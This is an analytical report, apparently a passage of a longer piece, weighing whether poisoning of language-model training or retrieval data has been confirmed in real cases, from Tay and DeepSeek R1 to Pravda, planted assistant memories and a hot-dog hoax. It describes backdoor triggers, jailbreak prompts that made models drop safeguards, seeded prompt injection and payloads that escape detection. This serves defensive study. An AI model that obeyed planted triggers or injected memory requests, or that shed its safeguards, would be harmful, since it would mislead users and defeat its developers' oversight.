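Suppose the engineer starts with a 1% suspicion that someone poisoned the model's training data with this claim. A poisoned model would give the answer 90% of the time, and a clean one 30% of the time because it can find the post by searching. If the chatbot gives the answer, the odds of poisoning rise from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. With search turned off, a poisoned model would still give the answer 90% of the time, but a clean one would give it only 1% of the time. If the chatbot gives the answer under those conditions, the odds rise from the original 1:99 to 90:99, or about 48%. Turning off search is therefore one of the most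 useful tests and takes little effort, but it doesn't show who wrote the post or why.

The best evidence that suspect text caused a model's behavior would come from training a second model without that text, as in a controlled experiment, but this is too expensive for a large commercial model. The developer could instead compare versions saved before and after the model trained on the text. Outsiders can do neither because they have access only to the finished model.

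The second condition leaves out retrieval data, although tampering with it is also poisoning. Retrieval poisoning is much easier to confirm, because a chatbot often cites the page it used and an investigator can see whether the answer changes when the page does.

### Who says there has been no case

CERT-FR's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* stated on 4 February 2026 that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, knew of no incident of tampering with the training data of generative AI. That statement is now ten months old and reflects only one agency's knowledge. Semgrep made a similar statement in 2026 about widely used open models. Banerjee, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, concludes in an undated post that no attack on pretraining data seems to have given a model a meaningful ideological bias.

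Others disagree. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, write that attacks on models are "already occurring in the wild" and give the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as their example. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI, rates techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where "realized" means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident. According to PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, poisoning training data is rated "realized", while poisoning a model directly is rated only "demonstrated". But the catalogue covers every kind of AI, and its case studies include a chatbot from 2016, so a "realized" rating doesn't imply a confirmed attack on a modern language model.

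People also sometimes retell experiments as real incidents. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) illustrates the danger of poisoning with four cases, one of which is the manipulation of Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION. Carlini and colleagues studied both, but they made no edits to Wikipedia and replaced images only in their own copy of LAION. Another case, in which poisoned data misled a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin, was also a research experiment.

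None of the cases below meets all four conditions. A little-noticed report could still describe one that does.

### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that was meant to learn from its conversations. Users set out to corrupt it, and it began to post racist messages and Holocaust denial. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Stuart Millar of Rapid7 calls this an early example of poisoned training data.

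Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in Tay, but it didn't explain publicly how the weakness worked. Tay posted some of the offensive messages because users told it to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning. Others may have come from stored conversations or from further training, and only further training would have changed the weights.

Tay probably comes closest to meeting all four conditions, because the intent and the changed behaviour are both clear. But it was much simpler than today's language models, which developers don't normally retrain on live conversations within hours. Even a full account of what went wrong would be little help in judging whether an attacker can poison a current model.

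### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, after rumours spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier. The company said the intern had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project, but that this had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. It called reports of damage to 8,000 graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars seriously exaggerated.

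Anonymous posts had alleged much more, including that the intern hid code in model files so that it would run when colleagues loaded them. ByteDance did not confirm this. PyTorch's developers mentioned the incident when they made restricted loading the default, but they weren't an independent source on what had happened. Chinese media reported in November 2024 that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), but a lawsuit is only one side's account.

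If the company is right, the case is important because an insider deliberately sabotaged a real developer's training. But even the most dramatic account describes only spoiled training runs and wasted computing time, and nobody has identified a model that later misbehaved for its users.

### DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) concludes that DeepSeek R1 was poisoned by training on a public code repository of jailbreaks, which are prompts that make models ignore their safety training. Pliny the Liberator, who publishes jailbreaks under that pseudonym, had posted jailbreaks for more than 25 models in the repository. In January 2025, a prompt that referred to this work reportedly made R1 drop its restrictions without an internet connection.

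They were right to rule out live search. But their post includes no training data and no confirmation from DeepSeek, and it cites one of Figueroa's own posts on X as confirmation. R1 could have been trained on other websites that mention Pliny's reputation, or the prompt might have worked with any name in it. The post doesn't report trying the prompt with an invented name or on a model trained before the repository existed, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

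Figueroa and Pliny also point out that someone predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to affect new models. R1 appeared about six months later. This is weak evidence, since developers release models so often that some model was bound to appear around then.

It is also unclear whether Pliny posted the jailbreaks to poison anything, because people share them for many other reasons. The evidence of intent is better for a similar trick with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. Pliny wrote that the model's search tool had fetched instructions "seeded into the internet months ago". Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks told The Stack that he would classify this as indirect prompt injection, although the same text could become data poisoning if a model trained on it.

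Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless present R1 as a successful backdoor. Banerjee is more cautious in his own post, which uses a different example, xAI's Grok 4. He writes that a short prompt containing Pliny's name removed Grok 4's safeguards because the model had trained on X posts full of Pliny's jailbreaks. He calls this inadvertent and says he knows of no evidence that Pliny has secretly poisoned public repositories.

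If Banerjee is right about the cause, Grok 4 acquired a working model backdoor by accident. The case would fail only the first condition, and it would show that a trigger learned from public posts can survive a company's post-training. But he gives no training records or comparison to support this explanation. Grok can also search X while it answers, so the first check is whether the prompt works with search turned off.

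### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites that has published millions of articles. Few people seem to read them, so researchers suspect that the network publishes them for the programs that collect text for AI. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims and reported that they repeated the claims about 33% of the time. Researchers at the Atlantic Council also found chatbots citing Pravda's sites, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*.

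A citation shows that a chatbot found a page, which it can do most easily by searching the web. Banerjee found no good evidence that Pravda's articles had reached training data and changed a model. He cites a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. The few references to Pravda almost all came from narrow questions on which there was little reliable information. The study attributes them to these "data voids", which poor sources fill by default.

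The two results don't necessarily conflict. NewsGuard asked about false claims it had already traced to the network, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. Such prompts should produce more false answers than ordinary questions. But NewsGuard did not release its prompts, so nobody can repeat the test to find out how much of the difference the prompts explain.

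Data voids also don't rule out a deliberate campaign. An organisation that wanted to influence chatbots would benefit from publishing on subjects that nobody else covers, because its articles would have little competition, like a false post about an obscure valve in Ostley's store. The study disputes the idea that the network worked by changing training data.

That could still happen later. INSS reports that the network has placed content in several language editions of Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. To confirm poisoning, someone would have to find this content in a particular model's training data and show that the model repeats it without searching, more often than a similar model that was not trained on it.

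#### A contract to influence ChatGPT

The intent is better documented in a campaign on behalf of Israel's government. Agenda Digitale's *"Avvelenare" un LLM è più facile del previsto* describes a September 2025 filing with the US Justice Department, which requires agents of foreign governments to register. The filing covers a $6 million contract, later expanded, with the US company Clock Tower X. One stated aim was to publish websites and content that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

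The Italian article treats this as an attempt to contaminate training data. The filing's wording fits that reading, but it fits an attempt to influence chatbots through live search equally well. The contract also includes software to improve pages' search engine rankings, and most of the planned content, at least 100 original items and 5,000 variations a month, was aimed at young people on social media and podcasts. The article establishes that a government paid for an attempt to change chatbots' answers, but not that any answer changed.

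### The hot-dog champion

A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and listed himself as the winner of a championship that never happened. Within a day, Google's Gemini app, the AI answers at the top of Google's search results, and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the journalist's account.

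Training almost certainly had nothing to do with it, despite Schneier's title. Developers need months to collect text, train a model and release it, and the developers of three separate products wouldn't all have finished within the same day. When the chatbots' answers mentioned that the page might be a joke, the journalist added a line saying that it wasn't satire, and for a while the answers seemed to treat the page more seriously. That edit would not have changed a model's weights, but a search program would have found the new text. Less than four hours after Schneier's post appeared, a reader commented with an answer from Grok that mentioned the post.

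The case is good evidence as a test of retrieval, because the page was the only source for an invented event, several products repeated its contents, and the answers appeared to follow an edit. The experiments with *PoisonedRAG* and similar attacks used fixed collections, so they could not show this on the live web. But one joke on a subject with no competing pages doesn't show how often the method would work on a serious question. The page's author was also a journalist making a point.

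### Memories planted by companies

Microsoft reported a more commercial form of retrieval poisoning in February 2026. Some websites have a button for summarising the page, which opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft found companies hiding a request in this prompt for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saved the request, it could favour the company in later, unrelated conversations. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries over two months.

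These were real companies with an obvious motive, so their intent is clear. The tampering affects one user's saved memories but doesn't change the model's weights, and the user can open the list of memories and delete the entry. Microsoft counted the attempts, but not how many assistants saved the request or later gave a different recommendation.

This is probably the clearest public evidence of poisoning in deployed systems, if the term includes retrieval data. Ordinary marketing departments were willing to tamper with assistants' memory once it was as easy as adding a button, which makes the lack of a confirmed case involving weights more interesting.

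### Poison as protest

According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, some opponents of AI discuss flooding the web with false or corrupted text, hoping to make scraped data less useful to companies and future models worse. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to change pictures in ways that people hardly notice but that interfere with models trained on them. Nightshade targets image generators, so its use is not evidence about language models.

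The protesters state their purpose openly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found text in Common Crawl from three sites with anti-crawler tools, and one tarpit page in the FineWeb dataset. Nobody has reported a deployed model that behaves differently as a result. It might be hard to tell if one did, because the protesters mostly want to make models less reliable in general, and a slightly worse model has many possible explanations. A developer that noticed the problem could also go back to an earlier version.

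### The cases compared

The table shows how far each case meets the four conditions.

| Case | Deliberate, outside research | Reached training data or weights | Changed behaviour in use | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Partial |
| ByteDance intern | Yes, according to the company | Disrupted training, details unconfirmed | None reported | None for a deployed model |
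| DeepSeek R1 | Unclear | Claimed | Claimed | Weak |
| Grok 4 | No | Claimed | Claimed | Weak |
| Pravda network | Probably | No good evidence | Some false answers | Points to live search |
| Clock Tower X contract | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Hot-dog page | Deliberate, but a journalist's test | Almost certainly not | Yes | Strong, for live search |
| Planted memories | Yes | No | Not measured | None published |
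| Protest campaign | Yes | One tarpit page in a public dataset | None reported | None |

In cases where someone clearly intended to poison a model, the effect on its weights is usually absent or unknown. R1 and Grok 4 are the two cases with a claimed effect on the weights, but there is little evidence that anyone intended it.

### What files reveal that weights do not

Security companies have confirmed many malicious pickle files but no poisoned language model in the wild, in large part because the two leave different kinds of evidence. An analyst can read a pickle's code to see what will happen when the file loads, and often which address it will contact. In the model that baller423 uploaded, JFrog traced the address to a South Korean research network.

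Weights give investigators no comparable starting point. An investigator who finds that a certain phrase makes a model write insecure code cannot tell from the weights which training examples caused this behavior, who wrote them, or whether anyone intended it.

A model can seem poisoned for several reasons other than an attack. Reese and colleagues describe image models that associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows include it. Such a natural trojan can look just like one that an attacker planted. Developers also plant triggers to recognise their own models. CERT-FR notes that some models have had limits or censorship built in from the start, so a model that avoids a political subject may be doing what its developer wanted.

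The contrast has exceptions. A pickle may show what its code does but not why someone wrote it, as the many test files on Hugging Face demonstrate. And the backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues trained wrote a command containing the address of the attacker's server, which would give investigators a lead. But they would have to trigger the backdoor first, and a payload that needs no address, such as a subtle flaw inserted into code, leaves nothing to trace.

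Evidence of intent will therefore usually have to come from outside the weights. It might be an access log, an altered dataset with a record of who changed it, a message between attackers, or a document such as the Clock Tower X filing. The developer, the attacker or the police hold most of this evidence.

### Four explanations for the missing case

Before the public can learn of a poisoned model, someone has to attempt the attack, the poison has to survive, somebody has to notice and trace it, and that person has to make it public. If $A$ is the number of serious attempts and the other letters are the shares that get through each later step, then

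$$\text{expected public cases}=A\times s_{\text{survives}}\times s_{\text{traced}}\times s_{\text{published}}.$$

With 50 attempts, of which 10% survive, 20% of those traced and half of those published, the expected number is

$$50\times0.1\times0.2\times0.5=0.5.$$

If cases occur independently, the chance of seeing none is then about $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, even though five attacks succeeded. These numbers are invented, but they show how several moderate obstacles together can keep the public count at zero, so the explanations below are compatible.

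#### Other attacks are cheaper

An attacker who wants passwords can upload a malicious file and may have some the same day, whereas someone who poisons pretraining data has to wait months for a model that may never include the poison. If this delay and uncertainty explain why there are no cases, we would expect attackers to mostly choose faster methods and investigators to find few planted triggers, even in data that anyone can edit.

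Attackers have plenty of alternatives to tampering with a model. CERT-FR reports that criminals used ordinary password stealers to steal more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts in 2022 and 2023, then sold them. It also describes slopsquatting, in which attackers publish malicious packages under the names of nonexistent packages that language models sometimes recommend, then wait for programmers to install them. Like a backdoor, this gets harmful code into a project through a model's advice, but the attacker doesn't have to alter the model. Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs told The Stack that breaking into Google's or OpenAI's training data would be very hard, and that poisoning the outside sources a chatbot looks up is much easier.

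A backdoor may also be less useful to an attacker than it seems. Banerjee argues that a backdoor triggered by every American codebase would probably activate during testing before release. Testers are less likely to find one with an obscure trigger, but it affects only the few projects that contain the trigger, so the attacker also needs a way to add the trigger to projects.

The explanation is weaker for custom models, because Paxton-Fear and Mada spent very little and neither had to wait for anyone else's training run, though a stranger's model still has to attract users. The explanation also doesn't account for propaganda and protest, where people are already trying to poison models. If investigators found planted triggers throughout public datasets, or criminals selling poisoned models as a service, it would no longer be believable that attackers weren't interested.

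Banerjee and Aarne think governments are currently unlikely to spend much on making a rival's models worse, but they expect this to change if AI becomes central to weapons.

#### The poison does not survive

Attackers may be trying to poison models and failing. If so, poison should be common in raw web data and rarer after filtering, and its effects should be weaker in finished models than in the pretrained models they came from.

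The research supports parts of this. Graf and colleagues found that few planted comments would reach a training set and that fine-tuning removed most of their effect. Even *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which is usually cited to show how easy poisoning is, does not claim an attack that lasts through realistic post-training. Banerjee compares attackers who post on the public web to people who "spray and pray", because they can't control whether a developer collects their text, keeps it or trains on it enough.

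But Hu and colleagues' malicious command survived three stages of clean training, and most of the faulty code from Poison Fountain passed public cleaning programs. An attacker who uploads a custom model avoids the filters altogether. Failed poisoning is therefore a good explanation in the case of crude text on the open web, but a poor one in the case of model hubs.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. Realistic trials like these would help settle whether real attackers fail because the task is too difficult. That explanation would be hard to defend if teams with no inside help repeatedly got a backdoor into a finished model. Repeated failure by well-funded teams would be the strongest evidence for it.

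#### Nobody notices

The attacks may have worked without being detected. Existing detectors miss even some backdoors that researchers planted themselves, and no one knows which triggers a real attacker would choose. Banerjee points out that people know only about the sabotage that somebody discovered. Stuxnet, for example, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. A backdoored coding model could similarly go unnoticed, because unpoisoned models also write insecure code.

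The lack of confirmed cases is consistent with this explanation but isn't evidence for it. The explanation can be tested, because it predicts that better methods will find old backdoors in models people already use. The near-constant paper argues that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poison first, and the defender can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Published weights do not change, so a scanner invented in 2028 can examine a model from 2024.

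Accidents should also reveal some of them. Suppose that a trigger occurs by chance in one prompt in a million and a chatbot receives 100 million prompts a day. It would go off about

$$100{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=100$$

times daily. If the payload were gibberish or a command to contact an unknown server, somebody would probably report it before long. A rare trigger or a subtle payload could go unnoticed for years. Hidden backdoors in popular models are therefore more likely to be narrow, while in a custom model with a few hundred users even an obvious one might last.

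A search that found nothing would count against this explanation only if it were likely to find any poisoning that was there. One option would be to scan the most popular models with a detector that rarely misses realistic backdoors, but no such detector exists for large models. Banerjee suggests another for developers who can prove that nobody has altered their stored training data since the model trained on it. They could run all the data through the finished model, which should set off any trigger the data contains, and watch for misbehaviour. This would be expensive, and it would miss the indirect method of Bouaziz and colleagues, in which the full trigger never appears in the data.

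#### Victims keep quiet

A developer that found its model had been poisoned could retrain it, release it as an ordinary update and tell no one. An announcement would worry customers and might encourage imitators. If developers are doing this, cases should eventually come out through a former employee, a court case or a regulator.

That is roughly how the ByteDance incident became public. The company dismissed the intern in August 2024 and confirmed it in October, after rumours had made it difficult to stay silent. ANSSI's statement also depends on what victims choose to tell the agency. A small company like Ostley might never report anything, because it would probably assume the model was bad and download a different one.

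AI companies do sometimes publish embarrassing incidents, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did after the breach of July 2026. But that attack had a victim outside OpenAI that could have disclosed it first, whereas a company that discovers that its own data was poisoned may be the only one that knows.

Many companies in several countries would also have to keep quiet, including developers who publish their data and would have less reason to hide a problem. That seems plausible for one or two cases but much less so for dozens. Banerjee and Aarne propose a US centre where developers and security agencies could share threat information in confidence. If developers used such a centre for several years and reported other kinds of attack but no poisoning, fear of publicity would no longer explain the lack of cases.
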